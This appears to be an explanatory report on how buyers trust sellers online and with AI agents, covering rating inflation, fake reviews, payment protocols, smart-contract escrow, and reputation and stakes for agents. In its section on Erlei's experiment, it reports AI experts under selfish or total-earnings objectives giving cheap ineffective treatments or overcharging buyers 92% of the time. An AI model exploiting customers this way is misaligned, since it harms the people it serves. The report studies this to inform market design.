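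Guarantees do not always improve sellers' behaviour. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, protected buyers take more risks, which can attract dishonest sellers faster than honest ones and tempt opportunistic sellers to cheat more often. Sellers on Eachnet received less favourable evaluations when buyer protection was stronger, which fits the model. Insured players in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment likewise met with less honesty than players who had promised a bonus.

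In the camera example, a full refund would leave buyers better off even if sellers became much less honest. Without protection, a buyer gains $17 on average when 90% of sellers are honest. With the guarantee, the buyer gains $28 if 95% are honest and $18 if only 70% are. But refunds cost $5 per sale when 95% of sellers are honest and $30 when 70% are. If the platform charged buyers a $30 fee to cover the refunds, they would have no reason to buy. A guarantee can therefore last only if the platform also keeps cheating rare.

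### Whether it still matters who the seller is

If platforms had fully replaced trust, buyers would not care where a seller lived, except for the cost and speed of delivery. International sales on eBay come closer to this than ordinary trade does. *There Goes Gravity* (Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues, 2016) compared the two for the same 61 countries and the same goods, and found that distance reduced trade 65% less on eBay. So if doubling the distance between two countries halved their ordinary trade, it would reduce their eBay trade by about 22%.

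The researchers attribute the difference mainly to lower search costs. In an article for the World Bank, one of them explains that exporters on online platforms no longer need to make phone calls, send faxes and go to trade fairs to find customers. Easier searching would help even if every seller were honest, so the 65% does not measure how much trust eBay replaced.

But eBay's advantage was also larger when the exporting country was more corrupt, and when people in the importing country were more uncomfortable with uncertainty. An earlier draft by Lendle and colleagues found that this advantage mattered most for remote countries that buyers knew less about. A platform's protection should be most useful in these cases. A buyer who does not expect to win a case in a foreign court can look at the seller's rating instead, and an honest seller in a badly governed country can build a record that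 does not depend on that country's courts.

The evidence from trade within the United States is less encouraging. Elfenbein and colleagues analysed nearly $22 billion of eBay sales between states in 2015 and 2016, excluding professional sellers with eBay Stores. Buyers could see a seller's city and state but usually not their real name or ethnicity. They still bought less from states that differed from their own in ethnic mix, religion or voting, even after the researchers adjusted for distance and for differences in income, age and house prices. Ethnic mix had the largest effect, and the researchers estimated that trade between Oklahoma and New York would have been 11% higher if the two states had been as ethnically similar as Massachusetts and Ohio.

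People in similar states may have similar tastes, which could explain some of this pattern, though it also held within product categories. Trust probably explains part of it too, because the pattern was about 40% weaker for sellers with eBay's Top Rated badge, which should make no difference to whether an Oklahoman likes the sort of art that New Yorkers sell. Cultural differences also mattered more for art and antiques, where buyers have to worry about authenticity, than for mobile phones.

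Buyers may have been wrong to be wary of sellers from culturally different states. After a sale, they were as satisfied with these sellers as with those from similar states. If both groups of sellers are equally honest, buyers underestimated those from different states and missed good deals. Elfenbein and colleagues also suggest that buyers may have dealt with sellers from unfamiliar places only when they had good reason to think them reliable. The researchers cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

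The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Lendle and colleagues compare eBay with ordinary trade and find that distance matters much less on the platform. Elfenbein and colleagues compare pairs of states within eBay and find that buyers still guess at a seller's character from where they live, especially when the seller has no badge. An agent that judged each seller on their own record could reduce this guessing, as long as the record was still informative.

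### How ratings lose their meaning

Ratings have tended to become more generous over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The journal version, published in 2022, reported rising ratings in five marketplaces.

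Better workers could have earned some of those stars, so the researchers compared the ratings with two other measures of employer satisfaction. The site had started asking employers for private feedback that workers and future employers would not see. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but by much less than the stars. The researchers estimate that over half of the rise in scores was inflation. In 2008, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average, and by 2015 employers who used that word gave 2.4.

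Employers were often reluctant to harm a worker's prospects. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% still gave four stars or more in public. After ten months, the site began publishing averages of the private scores, grouped so that workers usually could not tell who had given which score. The private scores started to rise at once, but the written comments hardly changed. Employers had little to fear from angry workers under this arrangement, so kindness seems to have played a part.

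Rating inflation also reinforces itself. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating harms the worker who gets it, so considerate employers stop giving four stars too. Filippas and colleagues expect inflation to be worst where people deal with each other personally, and milder where they rate products or restaurants.

Inflated ratings can leave a buyer with too little information to trade. Suppose 60% of camera sellers are honest. If 60% of honest sellers and 10% of cheats have a perfect score, then 90% of sellers with a perfect score are honest, which is above the 77% that the purchase requires. If inflation gives a perfect score to 95% of honest sellers and 70% of cheats, only 67% of those with one are honest, and the buyer should not pay.

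Fear of retaliation can also make ratings too generous. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could answer a buyer's bad rating with one of their own. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay stopped sellers from doing this. Rules about who may rate whom therefore affect how people trade as well as the ratings they give.

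Low prices can also distort ratings without anyone being dishonest. In the *Harvesting Ratings* model, customers judge whether a purchase was good value, and only some leave a rating. Later buyers see the favourable ratings but cannot tell whether they reflect high quality or a low price. A new seller could therefore build a good record on cheap sales and then charge more.

Other sellers buy their reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. When they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for newer products. This suggests sellers mostly used fake reviews to promote poor products, rather than to help good new ones get noticed.

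AI makes convincing reviews much easier to write, but a seller who wants a review to carry a "verified purchase" label still needs someone to place an order, and usually has to refund them. AI therefore probably helps fraudsters most on sites where anyone can post without buying. Filippas and colleagues detected inflation in star ratings by checking them against written comments. AI weakens that check, because a fraudster can now produce any number of detailed and apparently heartfelt comments.

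A real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint, so an AI-written review is not necessarily fake. A platform that removed everything that looked machine-written would lose some honest reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews instead targets reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's identity or experience, including AI-generated fakes.

Platforms remove fake reviews on a large scale. Amazon reported blocking more than 275 million suspected fakes in 2024. That number could grow because fraud is increasing or because detection is improving, and it does not measure how many fakes customers still see. Shoppers have to rely on the platform to detect fakes well because it can look for connections between accounts, payments and deliveries that they cannot see.

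### Relying on the platform

Buyers also depend on the platform's private data to tell good sellers from those who merely avoid complaints. Nosko and Tadelis found in 2015 that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and that a seller at the tenth percentile still had 98.2%. They therefore used eBay's data to calculate the share of all sales that led to a positive rating, treating a buyer's silence as a bad sign. Buyers could not calculate this share themselves. Two sellers with 100% positive ratings look the same to a buyer, but if 80% of one seller's customers left praise and only 40% of the other's did, the first is probably the better choice.

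Nosko and Tadelis also found that buyers judge the whole site by individual purchases, so after a bad one they are less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again. The seller responsible bears only a small part of that loss, because most of the lost sales would have gone to other sellers. The platform loses its fees on all of them, so it has a stronger reason than any single seller to prevent bad purchases. In a large experiment, eBay made sellers who did well on the hidden measure more prominent in its search results, and buyers who saw those results were more likely to return.

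A platform's interests still differ from a buyer's. The platform earns fees from mediocre sellers as well as good ones, and it may tolerate generous ratings because they encourage people to buy. It can also decide a refund claim in favour of a large seller it does not want to lose.

Online marketplaces have therefore replaced part of the trust that buyers needed in sellers with reliance on the platform. With a guarantee that always pays, the camera buyer needs only 25% of sellers to be honest. If the platform rejects 5% of valid claims, a cheated buyer loses $15 on average, counting the trouble of making the claim, and the required share of honest sellers rises to 33%. If it rejects half of valid claims, the average loss is $60 and the required share is 67%, not far below the 77% needed with no guarantee.

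## Commitments that can be checked and enforced by software

A marketplace guarantee protects buyers only if the platform decides claims fairly, and buyers can rarely check whether it does. Engineers are building systems that could reduce this reliance on platforms by having the buyer's and seller's AI agents exchange promises that software can check and sometimes carry out.

A commitment is a promise that limits what its maker can do later or leaves them worse off if they break it. A camera seller who writes "I'll post it tomorrow" has made a promise but hardly a commitment, because they lose nothing by breaking it. A commitment is verifiable if the other side can check its content and fulfilment before relying on it. For example, the seller can check that the buyer's money is in escrow before posting the camera.

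Four arrangements often go by the name of commitment, though they protect against different things:

| Arrangement | In the camera sale | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed authorisation | The buyer signs a file allowing their agent to spend up to $110 on a camera | Whether the seller will send it |
| Promise with a penalty | The seller puts down $50 and loses it if the camera never arrives | Who decides whether it arrived |
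| Payment that executes itself | A program pays the seller when it receives a report of delivery | Whether the report is true |
| Published decision rule | The seller reveals the rule that their agent uses to set prices | Whether the agent follows the rule, and whether it is fair |

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks their agent to get a working camera of a particular model by Friday for at most $110. The agent could use separate systems for permission, small payments and escrow, though few purchases would need all three.

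The agent first needs permission to spend. Google has launched a protocol for this, and more than 60 firms support it, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer reads and signs the limits on a screen run by fixed code, with no AI model involved. The signed file, called a mandate, names the agent's digital key, so a thief who copied the file could not use it without that key. The mandate should also expire as soon as the task allows.

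The agent finds a $100 listing and checks whether that camera has been reported stolen. A database charges five cents for the answer, less than the fee on a typical card payment. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, handles payments this small. When the agent requests the record, the database's server replies with a demand for payment. The agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The payment goes onto a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and the agent repeats its request with proof of payment. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* explains that an agent paying this way needs no account with the seller and no human approval.

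The proof shows only that the agent paid. The buyer still has to trust the database to reply and to be right. If no reply comes, the buyer loses only five cents, so for an answer worth $2, the required trust is 0.05/2, or 2.5%. A wrong reply could cost the buyer the whole $100 if the camera turns out to be stolen.

If the record is clean, the agent goes to the checkout. The seller's website signs a file that lists the camera and its price. The agent signs a second mandate containing the file's hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. The seller's software checks that the purchase is within the buyer's limits. The company that holds the buyer's payment details makes a similar check before letting the agent pay.

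These signatures prove that the buyer allowed a purchase of this kind and that the seller offered this camera at this price. They protect the seller from a buyer who later denies placing the order, and the buyer from an agent that tries to spend $500. But the camera may be broken or may not exist. The buyer would still lose $100 if the seller cheated, so the required trust in the seller remains 77%. In a dispute, the files could help prove what the seller advertised, but AP2 does not cover how to resolve it.

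Signatures also depend on cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Card networks are adapting their systems to agents. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the customer's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute for the real card number. It protects the card details, but the buyer's protection against a dishonest seller comes from the right to dispute the charge, as it does when people shop for themselves.

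### Escrow without a platform

A buyer who wants more protection can use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard form of escrow for the Ethereum blockchain. They designed it for agents that hire each other, but a camera sale can follow the same steps:

1. The buyer's agent describes the camera, sets a deadline and names an evaluator.
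2. The two sides agree a price, and the buyer's agent pays it into the contract. The buyer cannot then withdraw it alone.
3. The seller posts the camera and submits a reference, such as a hash of the shipping record.
4. The evaluator either approves, and the contract pays the seller, or rejects, and the contract refunds the buyer. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, the buyer can get the money back.

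The seller can check that the money is there, and both sides can check who can release it. They have to trust the evaluator for the rest. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and their standard provides no appeal. The buyer may act as evaluator, in which case the seller has to trust the buyer. Even an evaluator who does nothing can hurt the seller, because the buyer gets a refund after the seller has already shipped the camera.

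Escrow protects the buyer less if the evaluator misses cheats, much as a guarantee does if the platform rejects valid claims. Suppose the buyer pays in $105, including the evaluator's $5 fee, and gets the full amount back if the evaluator rejects the camera. Required trust is 17% if the evaluator catches 95% of cheats, but 68% if it catches only half.

The sample code published with the standard makes this problem worse. It pays the evaluator's fee only on approval, so an evaluator who rejects a broken camera earns nothing.

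*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that smart contracts can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation, and the hired agent submits a mathematical proof that it has done the work. The contract checks the proof itself, so it can pay without an evaluator. This method doesn't extend to the delivery of physical goods, because a mathematical proof can't show, for example, that a box contains a working camera.

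### How widely agents use these systems

Payment companies are preparing for far more agent purchases than they now handle. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hobart-Williams reported the same week in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) that agents were still making few purchases, though payments between businesses looked more promising. ERC-8183 was still a draft in November 2026.

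x402 is the most widely deployed protocol for agents that buy data and computing power, according to Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the value of its payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. eBay's American site averaged about $3 billion of sales a month in 2020.

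OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock in which 76% of agents' transactions were for less than 30 cents. Agents are therefore mostly buying things that never required much trust, because buyers had so little to lose.

Estimates of the number of x402 payments vary widely. Crowdfund Insider reports more than 100 million within about three quarters, while CryptoSlate reports a peak of 4.85 million a month. Even at that rate, the total over nine months would be only about 44 million. Any program can pay through x402, whether or not it contains an AI model, so neither figure counts only agents' purchases.

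### Programs that read each other's code

Escrow needs someone to hold the money and someone to report what happened. Two programs may need neither if each can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose that the camera is worth $80 to the seller, and that the buyer and seller have to act at the same time:

| | Seller sends the camera | Seller keeps the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays $100 | Buyer +$30, seller +$20 | Buyer −$100, seller +$100 |
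| Buyer does not pay | Buyer +$130, seller −$80 | Both $0 |

Each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested traders both cheat and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trading repeatedly can solve it, but these two will never meet again.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. Suppose the buyer and seller both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat." The programs match, so the buyer pays and the seller sends the camera. If the seller submits a different program in order to keep the camera, the buyer's program detects the difference and does not pay. The seller would give up $20 by switching, and the buyer has no reason to switch either.

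This cooperation is fragile, because one extra space in either program would end it. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright a small share of the time, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them, because any chain of simulations eventually reaches the 1% case. A seller's program that always cheats would receive the $100 only 1% of the time, for an average of $1 instead of the $20 it could have earned by cooperating.

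AI agents do not fit this theory neatly. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how it will behave in every deal. Each side also has to know that the program it read is the one now running. Xu suggests running the programs in secure areas of a processor that can certify which code they ran. Finally, the seller's program can release a file or a payment, but it cannot mail a camera, so the seller could still keep the camera after the program had agreed to send it.

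### When buyers can see how an agent decides

An agent's instructions are much easier to read than its model. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested whether showing these instructions to buyers would help in a market for credence goods. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment fixed small problems, and an expensive one fixed both. Buyers paid for the treatment whether or not it worked, and earned 10 points if it did. They could also decline to deal with the expert and receive 1.6 points.

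Human experts could decide prices and treatments themselves or leave those decisions to an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version they also chose the model's objective. The main options were to maximise the expert's earnings, to maximise the total earnings of expert and buyer, or to be fair to both. Only some buyers could see the chosen objective.

When no rules constrained the experts and buyers could not see the objectives experts had given their AI models, 53% of buyers chose a selfish AI expert and 20% chose one that maximised total earnings. Selfish AI experts charged less but gave everyone the cheap treatment. When buyers could see the objectives, only 11% chose a selfish AI expert and 58% chose one that maximised total earnings. More buyers took part, and their average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Experts who gave their AI model an honest objective therefore won customers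 both from selfish rivals and from experts who did the work themselves.

Hidden objectives reversed the incentives. Experts earned the most when every AI expert was selfish and buyers could not see this. Buyers in that market averaged 1.2 points, less than if they had all stayed out of it.

In a separate comparison where buyers could not see the experts' objectives, 66% were willing to use a human expert, but only 44% to 50% were willing to use an AI one. The gap disappeared when the rules required experts to solve the problem, so that buyers no longer had to trust them to do it.

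In the experiment, Erlei guaranteed that the displayed objective was the one in use. A real buyer would need proof of that and would need to understand what the objective permits. Maximising total earnings permits overcharging, even though it sounds generous, because overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the expert and leaves the total unchanged. In simulations where experts had to solve the problem, AI experts with this objective overcharged 92% of the time.

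### When proof of a pricing rule matters

Sellers can also use AI agents to set a different price for each buyer. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. These prices cut consumers' total gains by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers paid less. A seller might promise to limit this practice, but a buyer who sees only the final price cannot tell whether the seller kept the promise.

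Xie models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate separately what the product is worth to the buyer. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of that value, and the buyer's agent insists on a share *σ*. They trade only if

(1 − *η*) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − *σ*) × buyer's estimate.

Suppose both shares are 20%. If the seller's agent estimates that the camera is worth $140 to the buyer, it asks for $112. If the buyer's agent estimates $130, it will pay no more than $104. The agents do not reach a deal, even though both sides follow the same rule. Proof that the seller followed the rule would not change that, but evidence for the seller's higher estimate might.

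Proof of the rule helps when the buyer suspects that the seller is exploiting private information. Xie predicts that it will matter most when the seller knows much more than the buyer. If the seller's agent has inferred that the buyer needs a camera for a wedding on Saturday, a price of $125 could reflect that need or the camera's condition. Proof that the rule ignored the wedding would help the buyer's agent decide whether to accept. When both sides have similar information, the buyer's agent can judge the price without such proof.

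Proof can also lead both sides to relax their demands. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the buyer's agent at first insists on 25% of the value, because the seller's agent is free to charge as much as it can. Once the seller can prove restraint, the buyer's agent insists on only 5%. The seller's total payoff is then 29% higher, before subtracting the cost of providing proof, and the buyer gains too. Xie chose the numbers to show that this is possible, and the model has not been tested on real data. In the model, proof can also harm buyers, as when a seller uses genuine evidence of a buyer's eagerness to justify a higher price.

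### Facts that someone has to report

Suppose the camera buyer uses a smart contract that pays the seller when the courier's system reports delivery. If the seller sends a brick instead, the courier correctly reports that the parcel has arrived, and the contract pays. A smart contract can act only on the information it receives. Programmers call this the oracle problem, because an oracle is any source that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world.

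Who is at risk of being cheated depends on who reports what was in the box. If the buyer reports, a dishonest buyer can keep the camera and claim to have received a brick. An inspector could open the parcel first, but a seller who stands to make $100 by sending a brick could offer the inspector $50 to approve it. A chip in the camera could sign a message confirming its serial number, which would prove which camera arrived but not whether someone had dropped it.

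The two sides could instead put down deposits that the contract returns only when they agree on the outcome. The deposits give both sides a reason to settle honestly without an outside reporter. But a buyer who has received a perfect camera could refuse to confirm the outcome until the seller pays them $30, and a seller with both the payment and a deposit at stake might give in.

A repair is even harder to check. Suppose a photographer sends a broken camera to a workshop, which finds a loose wire that would cost $20 to fix but replaces the whole shutter for $90. The evaluator switches on the camera, finds that it works and releases the $90. The evaluator was honest and the contract worked as intended, but the photographer paid $70 too much.

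A visible objective would help only if the agent had the right facts. The AI experts in Erlei's experiment received a perfect diagnosis of every problem, whereas a workshop's agent would depend on the technician's photographs and readings. Legal liability has a similar weakness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) points out that it is often impossible to prove an expert's fraud or negligence. An agent that had thousands of repair records might find that one workshop replaces shutters three times as often as others. Customers would then have a reason to avoid that workshop, but the records would not show which customers it had cheated.

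### Contracts that cannot foresee everything

A long-term contract may go wrong even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a camera maker agrees to buy lenses from a supplier for ten years, and a smart contract fines the supplier $50,000 for any late delivery. In the fourth year, an earthquake closes the supplier's port and delays a shipment. Two firms that wanted to keep working together would probably waive the fine, but the smart contract collects it automatically.

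The firms could have added an exception for earthquakes, but not for every event that might matter over ten years. A government may ban the lens coating, or a new type of camera may need a different lens. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the key question is then who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The firms could give that right to an AI agent, which would be quicker and cheaper than a court. They would then have to trust the agent's judgement, and whoever chose or trained it.

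They could also split the ten years into 120 monthly jobs, each with its own escrow. Neither side would risk more than a month's lenses or payment. But if the supplier had spent $5 million on a production line for this one customer, the camera maker could threaten to leave after a year unless the price fell to $6. The supplier needs a promise about the later years, which are the hardest to write rules for. Even some software tasks raise this problem. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one participant noted that a single cycle of payment, delivery and approval does not suit an investment that an agent must open now and close later.

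Automatic execution can also enforce mistakes in the code. The written rules of ERC-8183 require a payment into escrow to fail if the price differs from what the buyer expected, but the sample code in the November 2026 draft leaves out this check. A seller could raise the price from $100 to $200 just before the buyer's agent pays. If the agent had allowed the contract to take up to $200, it would take the full $200, and an evaluator who checked only the camera and not the price would release the money to the seller.

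People can guard against such errors by giving someone the power to change the program, as the sample code does with its administrator. The buyer and seller then have to trust the administrator as well. Without that power, mistakes can be very hard to correct. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and diverted roughly $50 million. Most of the network agreed to alter the ledger so that investors could recover their money. A minority refused, arguing that the result of the code should stand, and their version of the ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic.

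## Reputation when an agent can start again under a new name

When no contract or evaluator can settle whether a seller did a good job, buyers can still look at the seller's reputation. But a reputation keeps the seller honest only if the seller loses something by damaging it, and the owner of an AI agent may be able to abandon a name with a bad reputation and register a new one within minutes.

### Why a good name keeps a seller honest

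Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that the prospect of future profit can keep sellers honest without courts. A seller who charges more than it costs to supply good quality loses future profits by cheating customers. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that sellers first have to build a good reputation by supplying good quality at the low prices that buyers will pay a stranger. The higher prices they charge later make up for that early loss.

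Suppose an AI agent sells people's used cameras for them. It handles $1,000 of sales a month and keeps a 5% fee, or $50. Its owner counts a dollar next month as worth 95 cents now, partly because the business might not last. Ignoring other costs, staying honest is worth

50 + 50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.95² + … = 50/(1 − 0.95) = $1,000.

The owner could instead cheat once and keep $500 of the customers' money. If nobody dealt with the owner again after that, honesty would bring in more, at $1,000, so the owner has good reason to stay honest. At a 2% fee, however, honesty would bring in only $400. The fee has to be at least 2.5% to keep this owner honest, so customers may be better off paying more than the lowest fee on offer. Buyers' agents that always look for the cheapest seller could push fees below 2.5%.

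Now suppose the owner can cheat and start again next month under a new name. If the new name keeps a share *x* of the old one's value, cheating pays when

500 + 0.95 × *x* × 1,000 > 1,000,

which means that *x* is more than about 53%. For example, a new name might bring in nothing at first and then recover all the old business at once. Cheating would pay if that took 12 months or less.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

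*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models what happens when anyone can change names freely. Strangers meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, so each would do better in that meeting by cheating. In every period, newcomers replace some of the players, and everyone can see what each name has done before.

If players cannot change names, they can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when name changes are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. Players could all threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious person or one mistaken keystroke would end all cooperation.

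Cooperation can survive name changes if veterans cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it, because a veteran who took a new name would be cheated again. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and they prove that no stable arrangement in a large population does much better. By their formulas, if a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. If a fifth leave, the loss is about 11%.

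Real markets have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick describe online trading of *Magic* cards, where a trader without a reputation had to send their card first. In the camera market, a newcomer might pay dues by accepting a lower price. If buyers think 60% of unknown sellers are honest, they will pay an unknown seller at most $78 for a camera worth $130 to them. An honest newcomer who values their camera at $80 will not sell at that price, but a cheat with no camera to send will accept it.

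A marketplace could charge for each new name instead of distrusting newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may be more than a poor honest seller can afford. A bond, which the seller gets back after behaving well, costs honest sellers less, but someone has to decide when a seller has forfeited it.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply these ideas to AI agents when customers may be unable to identify the agents' owners. They describe an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good its ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Both help the agent get business. In the numerical version of their model, the share of its maximum business that an agent handles is the square root of the product of level and maturity. An agent with perfect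 ratings but a maturity of 0.04 therefore gets a fifth of the business it would get with a maturity of 1.

Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals a share of the business it handles. After stealing, it pays a reset cost for setting up again and winning back customers, and continues with a worse record or under a new name.

A better reputation gives the agent more future fees to lose, but it also gives it access to more of other people's money. For the camera-selling agent, an extra $100 of monthly business adds $100 to the value of future fees and $50 to what the owner could steal, so a better reputation gives the owner more reason to be honest. If the owner values next month's dollar at only 85 cents, the same extra business adds about $33 to the value of future fees but still adds $50 to what the owner could steal, so the owner becomes more tempted to cheat as customers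 come to trust the agent more.

This comparison is reliable when reputation changes slowly. Gatta and colleagues found that in simulations where it changed faster, temptation could rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others. So buyers cannot assume the agent with the best record is the safest. They also need to know how much an agent could steal and how much its owner cares about future business.

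An agent that cheats may not even need a new name. If each month's ratings make up a tenth of the score, a month of fraud reduces a perfect score from 1 to 0.9. An agent with a mature record then loses only about 5% of its business, so its name keeps far more than the 53% of its value needed to make cheating profitable. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a cheat to start from scratch generally deterred more cheating than letting it continue with a damaged record. A marketplace may therefore protect buyers better by removing a cheat's name than by lowering its score.

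### How large a stake has to be

A marketplace can also require a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Gatta and colleagues calculate how large the stake must be to make cheating unprofitable within a single period. Write *v* for the business handled, *θ* for the share the agent can steal, *f* for its fee, *r* for the reset cost, *s* for the stake as a share of business, and *a* for the cost of tying up each dollar of stake. In that period,

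cheating earns (*θ* − *s*)*v* − *r*, and

honesty earns *fv* − *asv*.

Cheating earns more if

[*θ* − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*)]*v* > *r*.

An agent with the best possible reputation handles the most business, so set *v* to 1. If the agent can steal half the business, charges 5%, faces a reset cost of 0.1 and pays 2% to tie up its stake, cheating earns more when

*s* < (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.36.

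When the camera-selling agent is doing its full $1,000 of business, the break-even stake is $357. Cheating would bring in $500, minus the $357 stake and a $100 reset cost, which leaves $43. Honesty would bring in the $50 fee, minus about $7 for tying up the stake, which also leaves $43.

The formula ignores future business. It gives the right answer if a new name would do as well as the old one, because the future is then the same either way. When a new name does worse, a smaller stake is enough. The table shows how good the new name would have to be for cheating to pay, again with a 95-cent value on next month's dollar:

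| Stake | Value of staying honest | Gain from cheating this month | Cheating pays if the new name keeps more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $400 | 63% of the old one's value |
| $100 | $960 | $300 | 72% |
| $200 | $920 | $200 | 82% |
| $357 | $857 | $43 | 100% |

With no stake, the figure is 63% instead of the earlier 53% because of the $100 reset cost.

The formula also leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which a cheat can avoid. And it applies only if a cheat always loses the stake. If the marketplace catches only half of all cheats, the break-even stake rises from $357 to about $729. Stakes therefore depend on someone judging the facts correctly, as escrow does.

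Honest agents also pay for this protection, since tying up the stake costs them $357, about a seventh of the monthly fee. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake can also make honest agents work less hard, because the extra business that good work brings is worth less when it requires a larger deposit. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also reduce its cost to honest agents. Because the stake grows with the business handled, it should exclude fewer newcomers than a flat entry fee.

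### A public register of agents

In De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, engineers proposed a standard way to keep agents' records on a blockchain, where no single marketplace controls them. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and the people or programs the owner has authorised to manage it.
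- The validation registry would store the results of independent checks, for example by someone who repeats a computation and loses a stake if they report the result dishonestly.

The first two have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. The developers withdrew the third for further work, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy.

An identity on this register can last indefinitely, but it does not give a cheated customer anyone to hold responsible. The token shows which blockchain address controls the agent, and one person can open any number of addresses. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's blockchain identity from that of the person or firm behind it. If the camera-selling agent steals $500, the bad ratings will stay on its record for as long as the blockchain exists, but its owner can keep trading under another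 number.

The owner can also sell the token, and the agent's reputation goes with it. On the earlier figures, the agent's name is worth $1,000 to an honest buyer and $500 to someone who plans to cheat once and abandon it, so the honest buyer should outbid the cheat. If both value a dollar received next month at 85 cents today, the name is worth about $333 to the honest buyer, and the cheat outbids them.

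An agent's behaviour can change even if its owner stays the same. Singh points out that an update to the AI model can immediately make old feedback misleading. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should cover the agent's operator, its software version, the payments it may make and the tasks it may perform, as well as its name. Buyers could then see, for example, that an agent with five years of good ratings had been running its current model for only a week.

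### What the register contains

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few had both a valid description file and a declared service that anyone could use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
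| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

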